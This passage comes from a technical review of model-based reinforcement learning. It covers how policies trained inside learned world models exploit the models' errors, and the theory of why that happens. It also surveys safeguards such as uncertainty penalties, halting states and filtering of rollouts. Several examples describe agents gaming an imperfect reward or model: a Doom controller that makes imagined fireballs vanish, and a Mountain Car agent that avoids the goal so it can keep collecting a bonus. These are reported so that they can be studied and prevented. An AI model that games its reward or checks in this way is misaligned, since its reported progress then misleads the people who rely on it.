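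If the true returns also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the policy with the highest estimate looks about 4.6 better than average but is actually about 2.3 better. Choosing by the model's estimates still helps, but half of the apparent advantage is error. Later in training, when the policies being compared are all fairly good, their true returns differ less and errors have more effect on the ranking.

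A policy network doesn't choose from a list, but its gradient updates have a similar problem. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analysed Reinforce, the estimator that DreamerV3 uses, with two kinds of reward error. Random noise with a mean of zero disappears as the agent averages more rollouts. A fixed bias $b(s,a)$ does not. With $K$ rollouts, the expected squared error of the gradient is

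$$\frac{V}{K} + \lVert \nabla B \rVert^2$$

where $V$ is the variance of the gradient estimate from a single rollout, and $B$ is the discounted bias that the policy collects on average. If $V = 4$ and the second term is 0.25, the error is 0.5 with 16 rollouts and 0.2525 with 1,600. The extra rollouts make the update more consistent, but it still points in a partly wrong direction. A bias that is equal everywhere does no harm in rollouts of fixed length, because the policy can't change how much of it it collects. The result covers false rewards on real trajectories, and a wrong transition model adds false states as well.

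The world model stays fixed while the actor trains on it, so a false reward recurs whenever a rollout reaches the same state. The rollouts also reach different states as the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that errors then compound along the trajectories the policy chooses. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) observes that an improved robot policy makes different mistakes from those in the world model's training data.

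### Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early, well-known example. In a scenario based on the video game Doom, an agent must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a recurrent world model on 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

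In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from shooting at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the world model's entire hidden state as input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The controller could therefore learn which movements pushed that hidden state towards a future without fireballs.

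They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Agents with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. The longer version of the paper explains that at a temperature of 0.1 the imagined monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does. The model had learned that a monster may or may not fire, but with so little randomness its predictions never switched to the outcome in which a fireball forms. The agent could therefore get a high score at this setting without a trick, and its training gave it no reason to learn to dodge.

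The encoder also made errors, such as getting the number of monsters wrong. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 still did well in the real game, so an error in the latent state doesn't always affect the policy much.

### A collapse that was invisible inside the model

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) trained a policy in a model of a much larger game, in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. The model tracks the position, health and other properties of 206 units directly, so it has no image encoder that could introduce errors. The policy learned only from imagined episodes of 1,400 steps and was then tested in real games against a fixed opponent.

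In two runs, the policy improved until it won about 30 of 60 real games, and then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and a lower learning rate didn't prevent it. During the collapse, Kieto compared real wins with several other measurements:

| Measurement | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|
| Imagined reward | 0.23 |
| Imagined experience points | 0.29 |
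| Imagined deaths | 0.16 |
| Imagined enemy towers destroyed | −0.10 |
| Randomness of the policy | −0.37 |
| Real kills | 0.84 |
| Real deaths | 0.82 |

The policy was learning to stop fighting. The model overestimated how many experience points a hero could collect safely, and the reward included a penalty for dying, so avoiding fights scored well in imagined rollouts. Removing the penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates. Kieto had chosen the penalty, so it was not a model error, but it made the model's error about experience points more harmful.

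A standard test on held-out data might have missed the problem, because the model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on games like those in its training data. On games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real number, and its predictions of hero and tower health 200 steps ahead were worse than assuming that nothing would change.

To estimate how much these errors reduce the policy's win rate, Kieto trained the same policy for 40 updates in two fixed models, with two seeds each. The policy won 49.0% of real games after training in the original model and 58.2% after training in a model that had also learned from the policy's own games. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3.5 to 14.7 percentage points. The longer runs that collapsed had only one seed each, and all wins came from one side of the map, which is also the side that always wins when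 the opponent's policy plays itself. The study therefore shows that a collapse can go unnoticed inside a model, but not how often this happens.

Model errors don't always do this much damage. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, tested over three seeds with ten episodes each. The paper suggests that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step helped, but acknowledges that the model may be less accurate in other environments.

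### When exploitation is unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation as a disagreement about which of two policies is better. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under the real transition probabilities $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ for its return under the model's transition probabilities $T'$. The two are exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

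$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

By this definition, a model that overestimates every policy's return by 10 isn't exploitable, because the ranking of policies stays the same. A model with much smaller errors can be exploitable if they reverse the ranking of two similar policies. The definition only requires that such a pair exists, not that a learning algorithm would find it.

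This definition of model exploitation mirrors a definition of reward hacking that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies differently in the same environment. The Mountain Car agent that avoided the goal to keep collecting its distance bonus is an example of reward hacking. The new paper proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. The proof constructs a second reward function that scores each state and action by how much more often $\pi'$ visits it than $\pi$ does in the real environment. This function favours $\pi'$, while the task reward favours $\pi$.

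An error in the transition model can't always reproduce the effect of a change in the reward function. Suppose one reward function gives 1 only for pressing a red button and another gives 1 only for pressing a blue one, whatever the state. Always pressing red is better than always pressing blue under the first function and worse under the second. The next state doesn't affect either policy's return, so no error in the transition model could reverse their order.

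Exploitation is hard to avoid because a policy's return changes smoothly with its action probabilities. Suppose that, near some policy, the real return rises by 1 per unit increase in one action probability and by 0.2 per unit increase in another. The model predicts the first rate correctly but predicts −0.2 for the second. Raising the first probability by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.1 then changes the predicted return by $0.01 + 0.02 = +0.03$ and the real return by $0.01 - 0.02 = -0.01$. The policies before and after this change are an exploiting pair because the predicted return rises while the real return falls.

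An exploiting pair like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. The paper proves that if the gradients point in the same direction throughout even a small region of policies, the model and the environment rank all policies identically. So on any set that contains a region of policies, however small, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same return. The result also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

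A neural network can't adjust its action probabilities in every state independently, so the policies it can represent may not include such a region. But the gradient argument still applies to the network's weights. If the gradients of the real and predicted returns with respect to the weights point in different directions, some small change to the weights will raise one return and lower the other.

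Exploitation isn't inevitable when the list of policies is finite. For reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues showed that under mild conditions there is always a different, non-trivial reward function that never reverses the order of two policies on the list. The new paper adds a condition missing from their theorem. It also shows by counterexample that there is no such guarantee for transition models. The counterexample has three policies. One earns every possible reward, one earns some of them, and one earns none. But every possible transition model ranks these three policies in the same order, so exploitation can't occur in this example, and it doesn't show that short lists of policies are dangerous.

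### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore calls two transition models $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if both differences in the definition are larger than $\varepsilon$. It then examines how long the effective horizon can be before a reversal of that size becomes possible.

The answer depends on $\delta$, the model's worst transition error. This is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real and predicted probability of any set of next states. If these predicted probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point, $\delta$ is at most 0.01.

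The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's predicted return can be from its real one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an effective horizon of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the sharpest version, proved by Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr in 2024, gives

$$|J_T(\pi) - J_{T'}(\pi)| \le B, \qquad B = \frac{H(H-1)}{1/\delta + H - 1}$$

If two policies are ε-exploitable, adding the two differences in the definition and rearranging gives

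$$\big(J_T(\pi) - J_{T'}(\pi)\big) + \big(J_{T'}(\pi') - J_T(\pi')\big) > 2\varepsilon$$

Each bracket is at most $B$, so $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than $B$. No reversal can therefore be larger than $B$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is:

| Discount factor | Maximum return $H$ | Largest possible reversal $B$ | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.7 | 50% |
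| 0.997 | 333 | 256 | 77% |

Making the horizon ten times as long, from 10 to 100 steps, makes the possible reversal 60 times as large. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for the horizon gives the paper's safe horizon, which can be written as

$$H_{\text{safe}} = m + \sqrt{m^2 + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{\delta} - 1\right)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\varepsilon)$$

If $\delta = 0.01$ and an engineer can tolerate a reversal of 1, then $m = 1$ and the safe horizon is $1 + \sqrt{1 + 99} = 11$ steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. At $\gamma = 0.997$, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00003 to keep the possible reversal below 1% of the maximum return.

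The bound is tight, meaning that some environment reaches it exactly. In one such environment, an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a trap, and then earns nothing. Going left is always safe, while going right has a 1% chance per step of leading to the trap. The model swaps the two actions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, always going left has a true return of 100, but the model predicts about 50.3. For always going right, the true and predicted returns are reversed.

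The agent can lose more than $B$, because the definition counts only the smaller of the two differences. Suppose going left is still safe, but going right leads to the trap 2% of the time, and the model predicts 1% for both. The worst error is still 0.01. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the real return is 10 for going left and 8.47 for going right, but the model predicts 9.17 for both. If the agent goes right, it loses 1.53, almost twice the bound of 0.83.

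In most environments the reversals are probably much smaller than the bound. The paper tried several models of a three-state environment at $\gamma = 0.9$, with policies that use the same action probabilities in every state. The largest reversal for a model with $\delta = 0.81$ was 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. Another model, with $\delta = 0.64$, had a larger reversal of 4.35, so the worst-case error didn't predict which model was more harmful. One model with $\delta = 0.14$ caused no reversal.

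The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and a known reward function. In a deterministic environment with continuous positions, a prediction that is wrong by a millimetre puts all its probability on an outcome that doesn't occur. Then $\delta = 1$ and the bound is $H - 1$, almost the whole return. An average error on test data can't replace $\delta$, because the worst error may be in a state missing from the data.

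DreamerV3's imagined rollouts last only 16 steps, but its critic estimates the returns after that, so the relevant horizon is still about 333 steps. If the critic were accurate about the real environment, only model errors within the 16 steps would matter. But it learns largely from imagined returns, so errors can spread from one rollout to the next.

### Combining dynamics and reward errors

Timor and colleagues measure a prediction error by its distance from the correct state, so an error of a millimetre counts as small. They also allow the reward predictor to be wrong. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ be the largest error in the predicted reward and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ the largest error in the predicted next state. For deterministic environments and policies, they prove that

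$$|J - \hat J| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

where $J$ is the policy's real return and $\hat J$ its imagined one. The constants $L_r$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how much the reward, the next state and the policy's action can change when their inputs change by one unit.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_r = 1$, $L_\pi = 1$ and $L_f = 0.5$, a reward error can change the return by up to 10 times its size, and a dynamics error by up to 180 times. The dynamics multiplier is larger because a wrong state also shifts the states that follow, while a wrong reward affects only one step. Reducing $L_f$ to 0.4 cuts the dynamics multiplier to about 64, so a latent space in which nearby states stay close together can reduce the effect of dynamics errors, as long as it doesn't make the predictions less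 accurate.

The proof requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ to be less than 1. In the example it is 0.9, but with $L_f = 0.6$ it would be 1.08 and the bound would no longer apply. The product can easily exceed 1 in unstable systems, such as a pole balanced on its end, where small differences grow. The bound is also loose. It held in all 525 small test problems that Timor and colleagues constructed, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual gap.

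They use the same bound to work out how to divide a budget between the two models. Suppose each error falls as a power of the number of samples, with $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} \propto N_{\text{dyn}}^{-\alpha}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} \propto N_{\text{rew}}^{-\beta}$, and the samples cost $c_{\text{dyn}}$ and $c_{\text{rew}}$ each. At the best division, the last dollar spent on either kind of data reduces the bound by the same amount, which gives

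$$\frac{N_{\text{dyn}}}{N_{\text{rew}}} = M\cdot\frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\,/\,c_{\text{dyn}}}{\beta\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}\,/\,c_{\text{rew}}}$$

Here $M$ is the bound's multiplier for the dynamics error divided by its multiplier for the reward error. In the first example, $M = 180/10 = 18$.

In an artificial control environment made of random neural networks, Timor and colleagues measured $\alpha = 0.11$ for the dynamics error and $\beta = 0.96$ for the reward error. Ten times as much data therefore cut the dynamics error by only 22% but the reward error by 89%. The reward error may have fallen faster partly because the reward is one number, while the next state consists of many.

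With their fitted curves, equal costs and $M = 1$, the best number of reward samples is:

| Dynamics samples | Reward samples |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,600 |
| 1 million | 130,000 |
| 100 million | 1.8 million |

Larger budgets should go mostly to dynamics data, because the reward predictor soon becomes accurate enough. These numbers are only an illustration, since the curves describe average squared errors while the theorem uses worst-case errors. $M$ is also hard to estimate. When Timor and colleagues calculated it from the constants in the bound, the predicted ratio was typically about 2,000 times too high on one set of problems. They got close to the correct ratio by measuring how strongly the return responds to each error, but this requires evaluating the policy in many altered models, which may be impractical for large models.

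The division matters mainly when reward labels take extra work to collect, for example because a person has to judge each robot attempt. An agent like DreamerV3 usually receives a reward with every transition, so it has as many reward labels as transitions. But if rewards are sparse, a million transitions may include only ten successes. The reward predictor then has very little data about the states that matter most, and its error may fall much more slowly than in Timor and colleagues' experiment.

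## Limiting the damage from model errors

The simplest way to guard against model errors is to put the model's uncertainty into the reward, but the sign of that term matters. Suppose an agent is comparing two plans:

| Plan | Imagined return | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 |
| B | 14 | 6 |

With an uncertainty penalty of weight $\kappa$, plan A scores $10 - 0.5\kappa$ and plan B scores $14 - 6\kappa$. The scores are equal at $\kappa = 4/5.5 \approx 0.73$, so the planner selects A for any larger $\kappa$. With an uncertainty bonus instead of a penalty, it selects B whatever the weight.

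A bonus makes sense mainly while new data can still correct the model. Suppose B's true return is either 14 or 4, with equal probability, and one attempt would show which. That attempt returns 9 on average, 1 less than A. Afterwards the agent can repeat B if it turned out well and go back to A if it didn't, for an average of 12 per episode. Over 100 episodes, it gets 197 more on average than if it always chose A. An agent that trains on a fixed dataset and then stops learning can't go back, so if it chooses B, it gets an average of 1 less per episode than with A for as long as it runs.

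An engineer can also combine the two approaches in one system, rewarding uncertainty for the policy that collects data and penalizing it for the policy that will do the task. Robots can collect new data, but each attempt takes time and may break something. Much recent robotics work therefore alternates between a batch of real attempts and a long period of training inside the learned model, with safeguards against the model's errors.

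### Penalties, halts and short rollouts

Most of those safeguards develop ideas from three methods published in 2019 and 2020. Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues designed MOPO for learning from a fixed dataset. It trains an ensemble whose members each predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state, and subtracts the largest predicted spread from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \kappa \max_k \lVert \Sigma_k(s,a) \rVert_F$$

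Here $\Sigma_k$ is member $k$'s predicted covariance, and the norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The penalty comes from a lower bound on the real return. Let $u(s,a)$ be a limit on the error in the predicted probability of any set of next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. A single wrong prediction can then change the expected future return by at most $\gamma u H$, where $H$ is the effective horizon. Adding up these errors along an imagined rollout gives

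$$J_T(\pi) \ge J_{T'}(\pi) - \gamma H\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

If $\kappa$ is at least $\gamma H$, the penalised imagined return never exceeds the real one. Sukhija and colleagues use the corresponding upper bound for optimism. But the lower bound requires $\kappa$ to be at least 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. With a weight of 99, an error of one percentage point brings a penalty of 0.99 per step, nearly the largest possible reward. The same difficulty makes the safe horizon so short. Yu and colleagues therefore treated $\kappa$ as a setting to tune.

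MOPO's predicted spread also includes aleatoric uncertainty, so the method penalizes the agent for every toss of a fair coin, even after the model has learned the coin's odds.

MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, uses ensemble disagreement instead, and draws a hard boundary. It measures the largest distance between any two members' predictions:

$$d(s,a) = \max_{j,k} \lVert \mu_j(s,a) - \mu_k(s,a) \rVert$$

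If $d$ is above a threshold, the model moves the agent to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the step into HALT carries a penalty of 9 in discounted future reward. There is no penalty below the threshold, even for a plan with 100 steps just under it, but a single step just over it can rule out an otherwise excellent plan.

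MBPO, by Michael Janner and colleagues, limits errors without estimating uncertainty. Its agent keeps collecting real data and trains on many short imagined rollouts that start from replayed states, as Dreamer's do. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be how far the current policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the policy that collected the data, and let $\varepsilon_m$ be the model's error per step. For rollouts of $k$ steps and rewards of at most 1, their bound on the gap between imagined and real return simplifies to

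$$2H\big(\gamma^k H \varepsilon_\pi + k\,\varepsilon_m\big)$$

Longer rollouts reduce the first term because the current policy replaces more of the old behaviour in the buffer, but they increase the second because each step adds model error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero once it reaches 0.1. The bound is useful only for showing this trade-off, because with these numbers it allows a gap far larger than the maximum return of 100. In practice, MBPO often used single-step rollouts.

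### Failures at the edge of a rollout

Short rollouts can cause failures even when the model has no errors. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Anya Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model in existing methods with the true dynamics, and the methods failed completely. Performance should have improved if model errors were the main problem.

For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor, the fixed dataset covers positions 0 to 10, and every imagined rollout lasts five steps. The agent can reach position 15, but only on the last step of a rollout that starts at 10. The update for position 14 uses the critic's estimate for 15, but no rollout continues from 15, so that estimate is never trained directly. If the estimate is 50 and the true value is 0, the estimate for position 14 becomes 49.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the estimate for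 position 10 becomes about 47.5. The policy then learns to move toward position 15, even though the model predicted every movement correctly.

A penalty on uncertain dynamics can hide this problem, because learned models are usually less certain far from the data. With a perfect model, the penalty is zero and nothing limits the critic's estimate, so the objection matters more as world models improve. It applies mainly to fixed datasets, since an agent that still collects data can walk to position 15 and find nothing there.

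Sims and colleagues proposed training several critics and using the lowest estimate. The critics' estimates tend to differ for states that none of them has trained on, so the lowest is usually pessimistic there. In 2025, Tianwei Ni and colleagues trained an agent from fixed datasets without deliberate pessimism, using imagined rollouts several hundred steps long rather than short ones. It generally matched or beat leading pessimistic methods. They found that long rollouts were important for reducing overestimated values, which fits the corridor example, because a longer rollout depends less on the critic's estimate at its end.

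### One signal for exploring and filtering

A fixed rollout length treats reliable and unreliable rollouts alike. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, instead judge each rollout by its ensemble disagreement, and use the same number to reward exploration. They add five small one-step predictors to DreamerV3, as in Plan2Explore, and train the policy on the predicted task reward plus a weighted disagreement bonus. Before each policy update, they filter the rollouts:

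1. For each step $t$ of the rollout, keep a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the disagreement in recent batches.
2. Flag a state if its disagreement exceeds $\mu_t + 2\sigma_t$.
3. Discard the whole rollout if at least 25% of its states are flagged.
4. Train the actor and critic on the remaining rollouts.

If disagreement at the tenth step has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the filter flags values above 0.5. A 16-step rollout can have up to three flags and still earn the bonus, so it can pass briefly through unfamiliar states. Each step needs its own statistics because disagreement normally grows along a rollout, as it did on all four of the paper's benchmarks. A single threshold for all steps would flag many states just because they come late in the rollout, and it did worse in CARLA.

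The filter's threshold is relative to the mean, so if the model becomes less reliable everywhere, the threshold rises too and about as many rollouts pass as before. Discarding rollouts can also bias the critic. For example, an action might lead half the time to a familiar room with a return of 1, and half the time to an unfamiliar area with a return of 0. If the filter removes the unfamiliar half, the critic learns a value of 1 for the action instead of 0.5. MOReL's halt would have trained the agent to avoid the action.

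Liu and colleagues trained their agent for 100,000 steps in CARLA. Averaged over five seeds, it drove 502 metres per episode, compared with 391 for DreamerV3 and 426 for HarmonyDream, the next-best world-model agent. Its crash intensity was 25% higher than DreamerV3's, roughly in line with the extra distance. On six control tasks, its average score was 608, compared with 457 for DreamerV3 and 542 for HarmonyDream. It also beat DreamerV3 on all five Atari games tested. However, Liu and colleagues chose these control tasks and games because DreamerV3 was weak on them, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

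In CARLA, the bonus and the filter each improved on DreamerV3, and using both worked best. The experiments don't include a version that discards the same number of rollouts at random, which would show how much the filter's benefit depends on which rollouts it discards.

### Starting rollouts near the decisive moment

Robot tasks often last hundreds of steps and give a reward only for success. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language-action policies inside a video world model, where a classifier decides whether a predicted image shows success. The policy update compares whole rollouts and needs no critic, so it avoids the edge-of-reach problem. But each rollout has to continue until the task succeeds or fails, so prediction errors can build up.

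Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts from recorded images taken just before the point where the original policy usually fails, so the model has fewer steps to predict before reaching that point. If a robot typically drops a mug at step 200, a rollout from the beginning needs 200 predicted steps to get there, and the mug may have drifted or disappeared from the predicted images by then. A rollout from step 190 starts with a real image of the mug in the gripper and needs only 10. They choose one such starting point per task.

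They also update the world model once during training. The first version learns from 1,500 attempts by the original policy. After the policy has improved in imagination, it makes another 1,000 real attempts, and the world model trains on those as well. The table shows success rates on two groups of LIBERO tasks, starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task:

| Version | Spatial | Object | Average |
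|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
| No update, 1,500 attempts | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| No update, 2,500 attempts | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| Update, but every rollout starts at the beginning | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Full method | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

For the same 2,500 attempts, collecting the last 1,000 with the improved policy added 5 percentage points. Starting near failures added 2.8 points, a small difference given that no spread between training runs was reported. Most of the total gain occurred without the update. Before the update, however, the success rate in imagination could keep rising while the real success rate lagged behind, much as in Kieto's collapsing runs. Afterwards the two rates moved closer together.

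Across all four LIBERO groups, average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning in the actual simulator reached 44.6% with the same number of attempts, and WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model without these safeguards, reached 50.9%. On three tasks with a Franka robot arm, success rose from 51% to 80%, compared with 64% for WMPO. On three tasks with a less precise arm, it rose from 16% to 29%, compared with 19% for WMPO. With 90 trials per method on each arm, the lead over WMPO is about 2.4 standard errors on the Franka arm and 1.6 on the less precise one.

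Jiang and colleagues also tried a progress score as the reward. The policy learned faster at first than with a simple success signal but ended at about the same success rate, and generating rollouts took about three times as long.

A single starting point works less well for tasks with several stages. If each stage succeeds 80% of the time, only 51% of attempts reach the fourth. The follow-up, *WoVR+*, starts rollouts from recorded states at the beginning of every stage and rewards the policy for completing that stage. The main test, packing a phone into a box, takes about 700 steps and has four stages: position the base, insert the phone, turn the lid over and close the box. Each version had 20 trials on a real robot.

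| Training in imagination | Complete successes |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| From the beginning, reward at the end | 50% |
| From the beginning, reward per stage | 55% |
| From a single key moment | 50% |
| From all stages, as often as rollouts normally reach them | 20% |
| From all stages equally often | 75% |

The last two versions used the same world model, rewards and starting states, and differed only in how often they practised each stage. With equal practice, the robot closed the box in 15 of 16 trials that reached that stage, compared with 4 of 18 when practice followed the normal frequencies. Shorter rollouts alone were therefore not enough. The lead over the 55% version is only about 1.4 standard errors, but the stage starts also reduced the time per policy update from 121 minutes to 28.

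Long rollouts from the start of a task also led the model to increasingly overestimate how often the policy would complete the later stages. Starting each stage from a real image brought the estimates closer to the real rates. But someone has to divide the task into stages, and the method needs recordings of a robot reaching each one.

Exploration can make predictions worse too, because random variations in the actions take the model away from its training data. *WoVR+* therefore applies the same random variation to a whole sequence of actions, which keeps the movement smooth. After 50 updates on two simulated tasks, success rates from random starting positions were 92% and 94%, compared with 74% and 86% when each action varied independently. On six real-robot tasks, the full method raised the average success rate from 39% to 56%, with 20 trials per task.

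### Weakening unreliable rewards

An alternative to discarding an unreliable rollout is to reduce its reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, multiply the predicted reward $R$ of each short video segment by a factor that depends on its estimated unreliability $h$, a number from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde R = (1 - \alpha h)R$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $h = 0.8$, a predicted success earns 0.76 instead of 1.

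The estimate comes from a separate network. To train it, Chen and colleagues had the world model regenerate recorded attempts and compared the predicted videos with the real ones by image features, depth and motion. The network learned to predict a score that combined these three comparisons with a measure of image quality. Once trained, it doesn't need the real video, so it can score imagined rollouts. In a test with 50 segments, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated, the network gave a hallucinated segment a higher score than a non-hallucinated one 94% of the time. Image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance, even though it made up a quarter of the score the network was trained to predict.

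Normalizing the rewards in the policy update limits the penalty's effect. Like SRPO, HaWMPO subtracts the average reward of a group of rollouts and divides by the standard deviation. If one of eight rollouts ends in a false success and the others earn nothing, the false success scores 2.47 even if the penalty lowers its reward from 1 to 0.76, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. The penalty only matters when the group contains another success. If a second rollout is a true success with $h = 0.1$, its reward is 0.97, and the true success scores 1.86 and the false one 1.34. Both would score 1.62 without the penalty, so the policy learns less from the false success but still learns from it.

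On three groups of LIBERO tasks, this raised average success from 60.9% to 63.7% compared with the same method without the unreliability estimate. Success rose by 8.0 percentage points on one group and 2.6 on another, but fell by 2.4 on the third, which did better with $\alpha = 1$, at 66.2%. The paper is inconsistent about whether its main results use a separate $\alpha$ for each group, but the numbers match a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.3. On a real G1 robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for a version of *WoVR* and 27 for the original policy. These differences could easily be due to chance.

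### Adjusting how much to imagine

The best rollout length changes as the model learns, so a fixed setting is likely to be too long at the start or too short later. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) measures the model's error repeatedly during training and adjusts two settings, the share $\rho$ of imagined data in the policy update and the rollout length $h$. The method, called MERL, works in cycles:

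1. The policy makes a few real attempts, and the world model trains on them.
2. The world model predicts the outcomes of recorded action sequences. The average difference from what really happened, in the images and in a progress score, gives an error $\varepsilon$.
3. A larger $\varepsilon$ reduces $\rho$ and $h$. The rollout length varies between 8 and 32 steps.
4. Another network estimates the error of each imagined segment. Segments with lower estimates enter the policy update more often and have more weight in it.

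Both settings change because the paper bounds the total effect of model errors by a constant times $\rho h \varepsilon$. If the error doubles, halving both $\rho$ and $h$ leaves this bound at half its previous value. The argument requires the error at every step to be at most $\varepsilon$. The paper acknowledges that this isn't guaranteed, because $\varepsilon$ is an average over recorded data.

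The experiments used LIBERO-PRO, which keeps LIBERO's tasks but changes the conditions. Every method in the table that trains further had the same number of real attempts per cycle. The last column shows the average number of cycles the policy took to reach a success rate of 65% on the longest tasks and 80% on the rest.

| Method | Final success | Cycles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 77.2% | 103 |
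| Fixed world model | 73.3% | 169 |
| Fixed world model with error control | 75.1% | 146 |
| Updated world model | 76.2% | 140 |
| Updated world model with error control | 79.7% | 92 |

Imagined data made the policy worse than real data alone, except when model updates were combined with error control. Updating the model without error control recovered most of the loss. In a comparison over three seeds, MERL reached 79.7% and an adapted version of *WoVR* reached 77.8%.

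The estimates for individual segments were useful but imperfect. Their correlation with the measured error was 0.68 for segments two to four policy decisions into a rollout, and 0.64 for the third and fourth alone. Policies trained on the most trusted segments had an average success rate of 69.9% over the course of training, compared with 66.7% for policies trained on an equal number of the least trusted segments. In another test on two real-robot tasks with a fixed set of demonstrations, MERL succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 24 for the updated model without error control.

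### Using the model without its rewards

Some world models are too inaccurate to train a policy on. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) use such a model without relying on its rewards. They freeze a pretrained robot policy that turns random noise into actions, and train a small network to choose the noise, but learning a new task can make this network forget older ones.

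If the world model is accurate enough, the network learns the new task in imagined rollouts, where a classifier detects success. An extra loss term keeps its actions close to those of the original policy, which limits how far it can exploit the model's errors. If the model isn't accurate enough, the network learns from real rewards, and the world model only generates situations from older tasks, where a KL penalty keeps the network's choices close to its earlier ones. This rehearsal requires no reward predictor, so it can't introduce false rewards.

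A rehearsal rollout has a fixed length but can end early if a success signal is available. A false success signal only shortens the rehearsal. It does more harm in a rollout that trains the policy on success, because the rollout ends with a false reward before later images can show that the task has failed. *WoVR* has this weakness because its policy update ignores everything after the first predicted success.

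To check a world model's accuracy, Tharwat and colleagues compared policies trained to copy real demonstrations with policies trained to copy the model's versions of them. On LIBERO-90, a larger set of tasks, the policies trained on the model's versions did far worse, so the team used this model only to rehearse old tasks. The robot learned new tasks, and its success rate on the old ones rose by 1.6 percentage points, compared with a drop of 30.8 points without rehearsal. On CALVIN, where the world model was accurate enough to learn from, the network trained on eight tasks in sequence entirely in imagination, and average success rose from 63.7% to 74.8%.

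### What the safeguards cost

Pessimism can prevent an agent from ever discovering a sparse reward. Before the first success, the model predicts zero task reward everywhere, so the uncertainty penalty is the only reward signal. Suppose a closed room contains a reward of 1, but the model predicts 0 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With a penalty weight of $\kappa = 1$, entering the room scores −0.5 and staying outside scores 0. The agent stays outside, collects no data from the room and never corrects the prediction. An uncertainty penalty is therefore a poor choice during the search for a first reward, unless a separate policy explores.

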